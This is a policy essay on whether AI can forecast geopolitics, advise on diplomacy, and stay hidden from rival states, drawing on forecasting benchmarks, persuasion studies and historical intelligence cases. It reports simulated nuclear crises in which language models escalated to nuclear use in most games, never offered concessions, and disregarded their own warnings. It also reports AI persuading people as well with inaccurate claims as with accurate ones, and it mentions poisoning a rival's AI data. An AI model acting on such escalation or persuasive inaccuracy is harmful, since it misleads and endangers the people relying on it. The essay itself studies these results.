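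The bias from picking the best of many entrants is harder to correct for. Suppose 200 bots enter a contest, and each has a 1 per cent chance of beating the best human through luck. If their luck is independent, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. Bots built on the same models tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers that figure, but the best of a large field will still look better than it is. Superforecasters raised this objection to ForecastBench in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Metaculus guards against this bias by choosing its bot team on one set of questions and comparing the team with the Pros on another.

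The same caution applies to profits. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and people heard about it because it was so large. It may well reflect skill, but nobody can judge how much without counting the traders who tried something similar and lost.

Tournaments also provide little evidence of how well people or AI forecast rare crises. Organisers need questions that someone can think of in advance and that resolve soon, which excludes the surprises that intelligence services most want to foresee. Even with the right questions, a forecaster with bad judgment may score well. If a tournament covers 30 possible coups, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of happening, there is a 55 per cent chance that none happens. In that case, a forecaster who had called them all impossible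 would get a perfect score.

### A claim about geopolitics

Few tests cover only political and military events, and fewer compare AI with people. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts by three AI companies with those of political experts and the Metaculus community, but it has expert forecasts for only six main events, too few to rank the forecasters. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* follows a conflict that began after the models' training ended, so they could not have memorized the answers. However, it tests whether the models reason coherently as the crisis unfolds, not whether they predict its outcome.

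In *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026) describe a model trained for military strategy and test it on 127 major strategic decisions from 1945 to 2020. They report that it predicted events 12 months ahead with 73.2 per cent accuracy, against 68.4 per cent for human experts, and had a Brier score of 0.176, against the experts' 0.203. If the test were fair, this would be the best public evidence that AI forecasts geopolitics better than experts do.

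But the training data runs to 2026 and includes campaign histories, think-tank reports and declassified assessments, so the model may have read how the decisions turned out. Its accuracy of 73 per cent is too low for it to have remembered every answer, but a handful of remembered answers would be enough to explain its lead of about six decisions out of 127.

The model's lead could also be luck. It is less than 5 percentage points, and with 127 questions, the 95 per cent margin of error on the model's accuracy is roughly 8 points either way. A question-by-question comparison with the experts might narrow the uncertainty, but the paper's summary of results doesn't include one.

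The questions and the human baseline also need checking. Imanov and colleagues call their cases "historical counterfactuals", but if a question asks what would have happened after a different decision, there is no real outcome to check the answer against. The senior officers probably knew the outcomes of many of the real decisions, so readers need to know what the researchers asked them and what information they were allowed to use.

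The paper also treats any Brier score below 0.25 as a sign of good calibration. A forecaster gets 0.25 by saying 50 per cent every time, so a lower score shows some success but is little evidence of good calibration. A smaller inconsistency is that the paper reports an average of 23 years' experience for its panel of strategists, but its own breakdown by rank gives about 25.

To make the claim credible, the researchers would need to record the model's forecasts before the events and have experts answer the same questions at the same time. Someone independent should write the questions and score the forecasts.

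### When a better forecast changes a decision

A more accurate forecast is useful only if it leads to a better decision. Suppose a government can spend $10 million on a precaution that would prevent a loss of $50 million. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 0.2, because 0.2 times $50 million is $10 million. If better analysis raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8, the government should take the precaution either way. If it raises the estimate from 0.15 to 0.3, the government should now take a precaution it would otherwise have skipped. Assuming 0.3 is correct, doing nothing would lose $15 million on average, so spending $10 million on the precaution saves an average of $5 million.

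In the mobilisation example, the holder put the chance of an attack at 88 per cent and the rival put it at 50 per cent. Both should take this precaution at either estimate, so the extra analysis gains the holder nothing. A precaution that costs 30 is worth taking only if the chance of an attack is above 60 per cent, so only the holder would take it.

If the loss at stake is 50 and the costs of precautions are spread evenly between zero and 50, the average saving per decision is half the improvement in Brier score multiplied by 50. A lead of 0.02, which superforecasters had over the best model in October 2025, would therefore save 0.5 per decision, or 1 per cent of the loss at stake. The savings would add up over hundreds of decisions, but the benefit in any one of them would usually be small. To gain more from a modest lead, its holder would have to concentrate on decisions where the estimate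 was close to the threshold.

Leaders also want to know how their own actions would change the odds, and AI's record on such questions is worse. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional forecasts, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in late 2026, cites experts who thought AI was still worse at these forecasts than top superforecasters.

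Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell a minister what to do. Suppose governments usually accuse a neighbour of planning an attack only when they have strong evidence of one. Accusations will then often precede attacks, even if each accusation makes an attack less likely. The minister needs to know how making the accusation would change the chance of an attack. Researchers at the institute are testing this kind of causal forecast with Freeciv, a computer strategy game that they can replay with a single change. Success in a game may not carry over to real states.

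### How much anyone could know

Some events are uncertain even to a perfect forecaster. If an event really has a 30 per cent chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 0.3, and its expected Brier score is 0.21. AI and the best human forecasters have nearly equal scores, but this doesn't show how close they are to the best achievable score. That distance matters for a hidden advantage because a better system has little to gain on questions where current ones are already near the limit.

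The limit also depends on the information available and how far ahead the forecast looks. An intercepted order to attack can turn a 30 per cent chance into near certainty, so a forecaster with secret sources may do much better than the best public forecaster. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow. No equivalent figure is known for politics, but the superforecasters' results show that some political events are partly predictable 300 days ahead. Today's AI hasn't existed long enough to test its forecasts of real events several years ahead.

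*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) concluded that no AI system could yet reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the two obstacles it identified remain. Wars and coups are rare, and the records of past ones are patchy and inconsistent, so a model has few good examples to learn from, though better record-keeping would help.

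The other obstacle they describe is that a crisis can depend on one person's choice, which may be impulsive. Their example is the Tunisian fruit seller who set himself on fire and triggered the Arab Spring. A better system might have detected that the country was vulnerable to unrest, and a government could have used that warning to prepare. But it is hard to see what data would have let any system predict who would set off the unrest or on what day.

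## Can AI improve diplomacy and strategic planning?

AI can help leaders find options and argue their case, but nobody has publicly shown that it gives better strategic advice than experienced officials. Its strongest results come from board games and short online conversations, where researchers can see who won or whose mind changed. In simulated nuclear crises, recent models reasoned at length about their opponents but misjudged some of the moves that decided the game.

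Decision support has at least five parts. Advisers list the options, work out what the other side wants and what limits it, and simulate how it would respond to each option. They may also look for a bargain that both sides would accept. Once the leader has chosen a plan, somebody should look for its flaws. In the mobilisation example, a system might list forty ways to deter the attack but be unable to predict which would provoke it.

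### Options and bargains

Military planners call an option a course of action. A staff drafts several, plays each one against the enemy's likely responses, and recommends the best. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose software to automate these steps. They present a design but do not test it against human planners, and they note that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature existing systems are. They also warn that a plan is likely to fail if it rests on a wrong prediction of what the enemy will do, so generating many options helps little without a good model of the enemy.

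There is better evidence that AI can find options people overlook, though it comes from a board game. In Diplomacy, seven players lead the European powers of the early twentieth century and reveal their moves simultaneously. In 2022 Meta introduced Diplodocus, an AI for the "Gunboat" version, in which players cannot talk. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports the observations of Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with Meta on a related system. Diplodocus repeatedly found strategies that experienced players would usually avoid, such as relying mainly on fleets when playing Germany, which is traditionally an army power. In one game it moved early into an Austrian home centre, which players would often treat as an act of war. Zijlstra hesitantly adopted some of these ideas. A minister would have more reason to hesitate, because a failed move in real diplomacy can have worse consequences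 than losing a game.

Bargaining depends on knowing what each side would accept. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 20. War is then worth 30 to each on average, so any split that gives both at least 30 is better for both than fighting. But if each believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each will demand at least 60, and no split can satisfy both. Better analysis could correct one side's overconfidence and make a deal possible. It could also show that side how little the other would settle for, and so help it keep most of the gains from peace.

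Meta's other Diplomacy system, Cicero, played the full game, in which players negotiate before each move and can break their promises. According to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Cicero reached human-level performance by combining a fairly small language model with planning algorithms, after extensive training on human games. This result seemed to show that AI could negotiate.

Later tests cast doubt on that. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. They also converted the players' messages into a formal notation that represents meaning, to separate talk about moves from the rest of the conversation. Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents but had difficulty deceiving and persuading them. It won mainly through better moves, so its victories are weak evidence of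 negotiating skill.

The game also leaves out much of what makes real negotiations hard. All the players in Diplomacy see the same board and know what the others need to win, but a foreign ministry may not know whether the other government cares most about the disputed territory, its standing at home, or its next election.

### Simulated nuclear crises

The first studies of language models in wargames gave reasons for caution. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario, and could not model meaningful differences between opponents.

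Payne, a researcher at King's College London, then tested newer models over longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

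| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Claude won eight of its twelve games against the other models, the best overall record. That is little evidence of greater skill, since a player with an even chance in every game would win at least eight about 19 per cent of the time. The reversal between Claude and GPT-5.2 when games had a deadline is harder to attribute to luck. But those games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause, as Payne acknowledges. No people played, so the results cannot show whether any of these models, all since superseded, would have done better than a diplomat.

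The models' predictions are more informative than their wins. On average, Claude's predictions missed the opponent's action by 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These average errors were moderate on Payne's scale, where nuclear signalling starts at 125 and the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450. Some of the largest errors came when a deadline was close. In one game, Claude was near victory on the eleventh of twelve turns. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

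In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it threatened, and then lost. In one, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive and GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign. In the other, Gemini predicted a nuclear threat and GPT-5.2 chose a "final nuclear warning", which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. Payne treats both as failures of prediction, but the second prediction seems to have been close to GPT-5.2's actual move.

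An official might want to use such a simulation to predict how an opponent would respond to a threat. In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. It isn't clear that governments would behave the same way. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, whereas every model used nuclear weapons in most of its games. The scenarios were severe, and the models' instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so some of the recklessness may have come from the setup. Payne argues that simulations are useful for strategy only if researchers check them against known patterns of human reasoning.

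The models also never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender, even when they were losing. An adviser with this habit would be bad at finding bargains. However, the concessions were all unilateral, so the games did not test whether the models could negotiate an exchange.

There is even less evidence that AI can help criticise a plan. British officials told Hughes and colleagues that AI could challenge analysts' assessments, and that one model could challenge another's conclusions, but these were only suggestions. In Payne's games, identifying a problem often didn't change a model's decision. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted a milder action. Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then escalated sharply on the same turn. Such criticism might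 be more useful to a human leader, who could act on it even if the model that wrote it did not.

### Persuading the other side

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence on persuasion. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

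The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the control conversation, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

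AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. This matters for diplomacy because a diplomat who speaks for a government in person would face the same limits, however good the AI advising her was.

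Officials also differ from the people in the experiments. AI's lead was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. A foreign minister's staff would know far more than either group, and would have instructions to follow and time to check claims. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators and politicians might be more persuasive than the people they tested, and that their participants were talking to strangers. AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later.

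These results apply more directly to a campaign aimed at a foreign public than to talks with its government. In talks, AI might help more by working out what the other side needs, an ability the persuasion experiments did not measure.

### Why strategic skill is hard to prove

A state with a superhuman AI strategist might struggle to confirm that the system was superhuman, even with full access to its own files. It can test an image-recognition system on thousands of pictures, but major crises are rare and differ from one another. Suppose better advice raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 60 per cent. The state would need about 200 comparable crises to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, even if it knew that the old rate was exactly 50 per cent.

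Feedback is also slow. A treaty may look like a success for ten years and then collapse. By then the government will have changed its advisers and its AI several times, and people will disagree about which decision caused the failure.

Nobody can observe what would have happened under a different plan. Cynthia Grabo, an American specialist in warning, writes in *Warning Intelligence* that analysts can rarely prove that a good forecast averted a disaster. A successful warning can even look false, because the enemy may call off the attack if the government prepares for it. Analysts who never warn can look much better. The political scientist Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), repeats a story about a British official who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was coming. The official boasted that he had been wrong only twice, which is about 96 per cent accuracy,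 but he had failed to predict either world war.

Opponents also adapt. After Hackenburg and colleagues coached 43 of the debaters for two four-hour sessions on the AI that had beaten them, the debaters made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount, but a government would have more time to study an opponent. The AI holder's best strategy might also work only until the other side recognises it, in which case good results in one year would be weak evidence of good results in the next.

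Replayable games such as Freeciv avoid some of these problems and let researchers measure skill very precisely. But only real cases could show that the skill carries over beyond games, and those are scarce.

### Warnings that leaders dismiss

Even excellent advice doesn't help if leaders don't act on it. Betts argued that major intelligence failures come mainly from leaders' psychology rather than from analysts missing the relevant data. Leaders often dismiss a correct estimate because it conflicts with their beliefs or because they have no time to think about it. He doubted that reorganising the agencies would help. Almost thirty years later, he still held that even the best intelligence systems would have big failures, according to a Federation of American Scientists (2007) notice of his book *Enemies of Intelligence*.

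In *Crisis and Intelligence*, Kitchens applies the argument to two American failures. In January 1968, nearly 70,000 communist soldiers attacked more than a hundred cities and towns in South Vietnam during the Tet holiday. Earlier intelligence had pointed to a large coordinated offensive and named many of the targets. But officials in Washington and Saigon had ruled out an all-out offensive. They were receiving more reports than they could absorb, and North Korea had seized an American spy ship the week before.

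Better AI would probably have helped with part of this. It could have connected the scattered reports and shown how many pointed to cities. It might also have narrowed a dispute over the enemy's strength, which analysts in Washington put at about 600,000, while the embassy and military in Saigon put it at 300,000. It could not have freed the president from the crisis with North Korea, or made commanders accept a figure that implied their war of attrition was failing.

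The other case is Iran before the revolution of 1979. American officials assumed that the Shah would survive, so they did not ask their analysts whether he might fall. An AI system could raise such a question without being told to and without risking a career. But somebody would still have to read the answer, and in the autumn of 1978 the president and his senior advisers were busy with arms control, China and the peace talks between Egypt and Israel.

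These examples support Betts only in part. Kitchens also blames analysts, who hedged their judgments and never finished a national estimate on Iran. And people choose such cases because the warning turned out to be right, so warnings that leaders sensibly ignored tend to be left out. Officials who gave the warnings also have an interest in blaming those who received them. Pielke's *The Politicization of Intelligence* quotes Robert Hutchings, who had chaired the National Intelligence Council. Hutchings recalled that the council told the White House in 2004 that Iraq's insurgency was growing and that the American occupation was its cause. He said that no one on the policy side wanted to consider this.

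More accurate AI could still reduce the problem by raising fewer false alarms. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, expected an attack in May 1973 that did not come. When he was right in October, he had lost the credibility to persuade his colleagues. A better system might have helped him avoid the first mistake. But even perfect calibration would not prevent all such losses of trust. If a system correctly gives three separate crises a 30 per cent chance of war, there is about a one in three chance that none leads to war. A minister who remembers only that three warnings were followed by no war may then stop trusting the system.

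### Too little trust and too much

Hughes and colleagues tested how 16 senior British officials responded to AI in a fictional crisis over election security. The officials received invented outputs from a plausible machine-learning system. They scrutinised these more closely than they would other intelligence, and asked for confirmation from sources whose reasoning they could follow. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to work out its cause. They would use its findings to start an investigation, but not as the sole basis for high-stakes action.

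This was a small exercise in January 2024, and the officials knew that researchers were watching. If leaders still behave this way, they would waste much of a superhuman adviser's value, because strategic advice is largely about causes. The demand for confirmation is also a problem, because the holder's advantage lies in conclusions that human analysts could not have reached themselves and may be unable to confirm.

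Details about uncertainty can also be lost before an assessment reaches the leader. Hughes and colleagues describe how analysts combine error rates, doubts about sources and other technical limits into a single expression of confidence. A busy minister needs something this simple, but "likely, with moderate confidence" could describe either a kind of case the system has handled many times or a new kind of crisis for which its past accuracy is a poor guide.

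Leaders may instead trust the system too readily. Hughes and colleagues warn that a leader who sees an early AI report of an imminent attack could keep believing it even if human analysts later judged the risk to be lower. They did not measure this effect, but the persuasion experiments give some reason to take it seriously. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false. A leader who asks such a system to defend its advice may hear a convincing case whether or not the advice is good. However, the German soldiers who used deepCOM were no more confident in their judgments than those who did not.

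Officials made both mistakes long before AI. Betts notes that a preference for the latest raw reports over finished analysis contributed to the American failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974. The failure in the October War of 1973 came largely from the opposite mistake, as officials disregarded signs of an attack because finished assessments had played down the chance of war.

A minister can make worse decisions by relying on an AI system too little or too much. Suppose the system is right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions and she is right on 60 per cent. If she follows the system every time they disagree, she is right 80 per cent of the time. If she follows it in only half of those cases, chosen at random, she is right 70 per cent of the time. But if a new kind of crisis begins, in which the system is right only half the time and she is still right 60 per cent of the time, always following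 it lowers her accuracy from 60 to 50 per cent.

She would therefore need to know when the system's accuracy had changed. Hughes and colleagues recommend short expert briefings before high-stakes decisions, as well as formal accreditation of the AI systems that analysts use. Both would work better for image recognition, where experts can measure error rates, than for strategy, where they may have only a handful of past crises as evidence.

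## Why does better analysis leave few outward traces?

When a government acts on the advice of an AI it trusts, outsiders can watch its soldiers, ships and diplomats, but they cannot see most of the work behind the decision.

In the mobilisation example, the holder's AI estimates an 88 per cent chance of an attack, while the rival's analysts estimate 50 per cent from the same files. Following the holder's work from the files to the final decision helps show what the rival could notice.

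### From the files to the decision

A government with superhuman AI can start with images, intercepts and public records it has already collected. A rival may know that the government has this material, but not how much the government can learn from it. Reanalyzing it avoids the exposure that comes with new collection, such as launching a satellite in view of other states or sending a spy who might be arrested.

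Better analysis leaves few outward traces only while the AI's holder can rely on files it already has. If settling a question takes another picture of a railway yard, the holder may have to order it from a commercial satellite company, which then knows which yard interests its customer. A holder that put secrecy first would sometimes have to forgo the picture and accept a less certain answer.

The analysis runs on computers inside a secure building, and engineers can test the system there by asking it to assess old crises whose outcomes it has never seen. Designers of a new bomb usually want to explode one before they rely on it, and an explosion is much harder to hide. The AI's computers and staff do leave some traces, but other AI work leaves similar ones.

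Old crises are an imperfect test, so the holder may also want to try the system on minor live cases before trusting it with an important one. Other governments could see the resulting decisions but would have no reason to think they were trials.

The finished assessment might be two pages long and go to a handful of leaders. Any reader could talk carelessly or turn out to be a spy, so the holder has a reason to limit who sees it. But generals cannot use an assessment they never see, and allies may refuse to help unless they see it.

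Finally, the holder might move two brigades, tell its citizens to leave the area, or call the mobilising state's president with an offer. An ordinary government might do any of these things if it thought an attack was as likely as not. The rival could still notice that the holder acted a week before everyone else, or that the offer addressed exactly what the president wanted. Either would suggest good judgment without showing where it came from.

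### Why a good decision gives little away

The rival can explain the holder's early move in many ways. The holder may have a spy in the president's office, a tip from an ally, an experienced ambassador or a nervous minister. Governments have had all of these before, but nobody has publicly documented a government with superhuman AI, so a sensible analyst would consider the familiar explanations first.

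A wrong explanation can still hurt the holder. If the mobilising state concludes that someone is reading its messages, it will change its ciphers. The holder's AI will then remain secret but lose intercepts that it relied on.

Luck also makes it hard to judge a decision by its result. Even if 88 per cent is exactly right, about one such mobilisation in eight will end without an attack. The holder will then seem to have panicked, while a rival that did nothing will seem to have judged well. If skill mattered so much that better analysis won almost every time, as a chess program does against a grandmaster, a fairly short record of successes would raise suspicion.

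The rival also cannot see what the holder would have done without the AI. If the holder moves its brigades on Monday, the timing suggests the AI's influence only if human analysts would have advised waiting until Friday. The holder could check this by having a separate human team work from the same files. The rival can only compare the decision with the holder's behaviour in earlier years, and a new minister or a recent scare could also explain any change.

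Many better judgments give a rival nothing unusual to see, because the old estimate already justified the same precaution and the government's actions don't change. Suppose the probabilities at which governments decide to act are spread evenly between zero and 100 per cent. Raising an estimate by 10 percentage points would then change one decision in ten, and even raising it from 50 to 88 per cent would change only 38 in a hundred.

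Better analysis is hard for a rival to detect when it doesn't change what the holder does, but then it doesn't benefit the holder either. The AI is useful when it leads the holder to do something it would not otherwise have done, and a rival has some chance of noticing that.

### How the Americans detected the first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. American intelligence had thought the first test would most probably come in mid-1953. CIA analysts repeated that estimate on 20 September, three weeks after the explosion, according to a collection of declassified records edited by Burr (2009) for the National Security Archive, a research organisation.

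The United States was looking for a test anyway, using a method that leading experts had doubted. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* recounts that in December 1947 a panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb project, expressed "grave doubts" that anyone could detect a distant explosion. Oppenheimer expected debris from a bomb exploded high in the air to be too fine and sparse to collect. In March 1948 Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of a small company called Tracerlab, spent most of a night on calculations and concluded that the hot debris would condense into larger particles. American bomb tests in the Pacific soon afterwards supported his conclusion and produced debris that scientists could analyse thousands of miles away.

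By the spring of 1949, weather aircraft were flying regular missions from Alaska with paper filters that caught airborne particles. The detection system's first 111 alerts all had natural causes. The 112th came on 3 September, from a filter that had spent three hours at 18,000 feet. Its radioactivity measured 85 counts a minute, 35 above the alert threshold, according to Northrup and Rock's account in the CIA's classified journal. Over the next two weeks, 92 special flights collected more than 500 radioactive samples.

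At first the evidence was ambiguous. On 9 September the CIA's director told President Truman about "abnormal" radioactivity over the North Pacific and listed an atomic explosion as the first of the possible explanations (Burr, 2019, *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*).

Tracerlab then worked out when the radioactive material had formed. Its chemists separated several isotopes, which are variants of an element, measured how quickly each was decaying, and counted backwards to find its "birthday". The birthdays matched, as they would if all the isotopes had come from one explosion, and Tracerlab's estimate of when the bomb had gone off was only an hour out. The mixture of isotopes also suggested a plutonium bomb very like the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki.

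*Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) describes how the Navy found separate evidence in rainwater. Plutonium from rain collected on Kodiak Island, Alaska, later helped rule out a reactor accident.

A rival trying to detect superhuman analysis would lack most of these advantages. American scientists knew what bomb debris looked like because they had exploded bombs of their own, whereas a government without superhuman AI has no example of its effects to study. The scientists could also check a doubtful reading with more flights and a chemical test, but no comparable test can show whether a diplomatic success came from an AI or a good ambassador. If the rival's experts wrongly believe that such AI is four years away, they may never receive evidence clear enough to correct them.

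### Would superintelligence leave anything to find?

In his Modern War Institute essay, Rehman expects no equivalent of the paper filters for detecting superintelligence, and doubts that either side in a competition could tell when the other had reached it. People might accept only gradually that it exists, especially if it doesn't resemble human intelligence. As evidence that governments misjudge each other's progress, he cites the surprise in 2025 over DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built competitive AI models at low cost.

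There may be no single event to detect. In *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) define artificial general intelligence as AI able to learn any intellectual task a human can, and write that it is not a simple milestone like the atomic bomb. In practice, a model reaches it by passing a set of tests under one of several definitions. A laboratory's own staff could disagree about whether their system qualified, and outsiders would have even less evidence.

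But a rival needs to know only whether the holder is getting much better advice than before, not whether or when it got superintelligence. Rehman's argument is stronger about the moment the holder first gets superintelligence than about its repeated use, which would give the rival more chances to notice something.

The history of the filters is also a reason to be cautious about calling anything undetectable, since the method worked less than two years after Oppenheimer's panel expressed doubts about it. Someone might likewise find a sign of superhuman analysis that nobody has thought of yet. That search would be harder, though, because an atmospheric explosion always scatters radioactive debris, while a wise decision may leave no physical trace.

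A government can also change its behaviour to leave fewer traces. A 1963 treaty moved American and Soviet nuclear tests underground, where seismic instruments could still detect them but they no longer left airborne debris to analyse. Invention & Technology suggests that the Soviets accepted this readily, partly because debris from earlier tests had revealed too much about their weapons. If a holder of superhuman AI learned which of its habits looked suspicious, it could change those too.

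Truman later expressed doubts like those Rehman describes among senior American officials. Time's *EX-PRESIDENTS* reports that soon after leaving office he told an interviewer, "I am not convinced they have the bomb." Yet he had announced the first Soviet explosion himself, and his press secretary had announced two more. The congressional committee on atomic energy replied that a board of leading nuclear physicists had unanimously concluded that the Soviets had tested an atomic device. A president who could doubt that conclusion could easily dismiss a list of another government's suspiciously good decisions.

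The United States responded despite the doubts. Early in 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, and in April an official report, NSC 68, called for massive military spending. A government may prepare for a capability that some of its leaders don't believe in, so whoever has the capability could not count on disbelief for protection.

Even if better analysis left no physical traces, people could still talk about it. The *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949) did not explain how the Americans knew about the test, and most of the details stayed secret for years. But the Soviets learned the method from spies at the British Embassy, according to Burr. The government also lost control of the announcement's timing. Several laboratories and two governments had worked on the analysis for three weeks, so many people knew the secret. Northrup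 and Rock describe a meeting on 23 September at which officials were considering a delay of a few days for more analysis. One of them took a telephone call and then said that a rumour of the test would be public within an hour.

### What the victim can do

Superior analysis differs from other secret advantages in how easy it is to notice and in what a victim can do about it. The table compares typical cases, and every row has exceptions.

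| Advantage | What outsiders may see in preparation | What they may see in use | What the victim can do once it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weapon | Factories, test sites, debris or tremors | Damage, and often who caused it | Build defences, copy the weapon or negotiate limits |
| Cyberattack | Little, unless the victim finds the intruder in its network | Failed equipment or altered data, sometimes with no clear culprit | Repair the machines and close the way in |
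| Broken cipher | Little, because codebreakers can work in secret on intercepted messages | Actions that seem to depend on secret messages | Replace the cipher |
| Superior analysis | Computers and staff that could have another purpose | Decisions that seem unusually well judged or well timed | Hide or falsify data, attack the system or build a better one |

A cyberattack may leave damaged machines for the victim to examine, even if the attacker's identity is uncertain. Sometimes the attacker admits responsibility. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the US government acknowledged using cyber capabilities against Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026.

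The closest comparison to superior analysis of public data is a broken cipher, because in both cases the victim may see only that its opponent seems to know too much. The victim can replace a cipher, which stops the opponent from reading new messages until it breaks the replacement. But superior analysis has no single remedy, because a state cannot replace the railways, hospitals and newspapers that reveal its activity. It can keep soldiers off their phones and put decoy vehicles in fields, but each precaution removes or corrupts only a few of the clues.

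Grossman and Goldman suggest more aggressive measures, in which a state could infiltrate its opponent's computing infrastructure, poison its data, weaken its models or degrade the systems that use them. They imagine two sides that both have AI to write intelligence assessments. One builds a faster, more powerful model that draws on a new type of data, while the other poisons the data and plants malicious software to activate during a conflict.

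The victim could reduce the holder's advantage by falsifying public records or attacking the holder's computers, but both measures have drawbacks. False records would also mislead the victim's own citizens and analysts. To attack the computers, the victim would first have to find them, and the holder might treat the attack as an act of war. If either measure failed, the victim might not find out, because it could not see whether the holder's assessments had become worse.

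The owner of a superior analysis system might keep most of its advantage even after a rival finds out, because the rival has no remedy. The owner therefore has less to lose from exposure, at least at first, than a codebreaker, who can lose an advantage overnight when the victim finds out.

Exposure could still provoke competition. The Soviets hid their bomb partly to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its nuclear programme. When the United States found out, it could not take the bomb away, but its response was close to what the Soviets had feared: it built more and bigger weapons. A rival that learned of superhuman analysis might likewise put far more money into building its own.

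### Large effects are hard to hide

An advantage large enough to matter should have visible effects, which makes a decisive one hard to hide. If the holder keeps getting better treaties, avoiding surprises and winning wars with few losses, its rivals will look for the reason. If none of that happens, it is hard to say how much the advantage matters.

Rehman's essay describes two ways superintelligence could matter. Superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that overcomes cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems. A successful attack like this would be hard to miss. Or its effects might take years or decades to spread, as electricity's did, because countries need time to learn to use a new technology. Slow effects would be easier to hide but would also give rivals longer to catch up.

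Wide use also makes secrecy harder. Grossman and Goldman argue that a working model in the field is always more valuable than a better one still in the laboratory. An army that fields a model must give it to many units, and each unit adds users who might talk and equipment an enemy might capture. A system that advises three ministers avoids this problem, but it can improve only the decisions that reach them.

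People can see a large effect without understanding its cause. In the Second World War, British controllers used a simple geometric rule called the Tizzy angle to steer fighters toward German bombers. According to Grossman and Goldman, it raised the interception rate to about 90 per cent when the controllers knew the bombers' altitude. German crews could see that fighters kept finding them, but they could not tell how much of this was due to better radar and how much to better calculation.

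The effects of faster analysis can be just as ambiguous. In Iraq in 2007, the NSA introduced a system called Real Time Regional Gateway, which combined intercepts with satellite images and reports from raids. It cut the time to get information to troops from days or weeks to hours or even minutes. Insurgents might have noticed that raids came sooner, but informers or extra patrols could have explained it. The system also used new sources of data, so even the NSA could not credit the whole gain to analysis.

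Even a large effect can go unseen. If the holder's well-judged offer persuades the mobilising state to send its troops home, the rival may conclude that the mobilisation was only an exercise.

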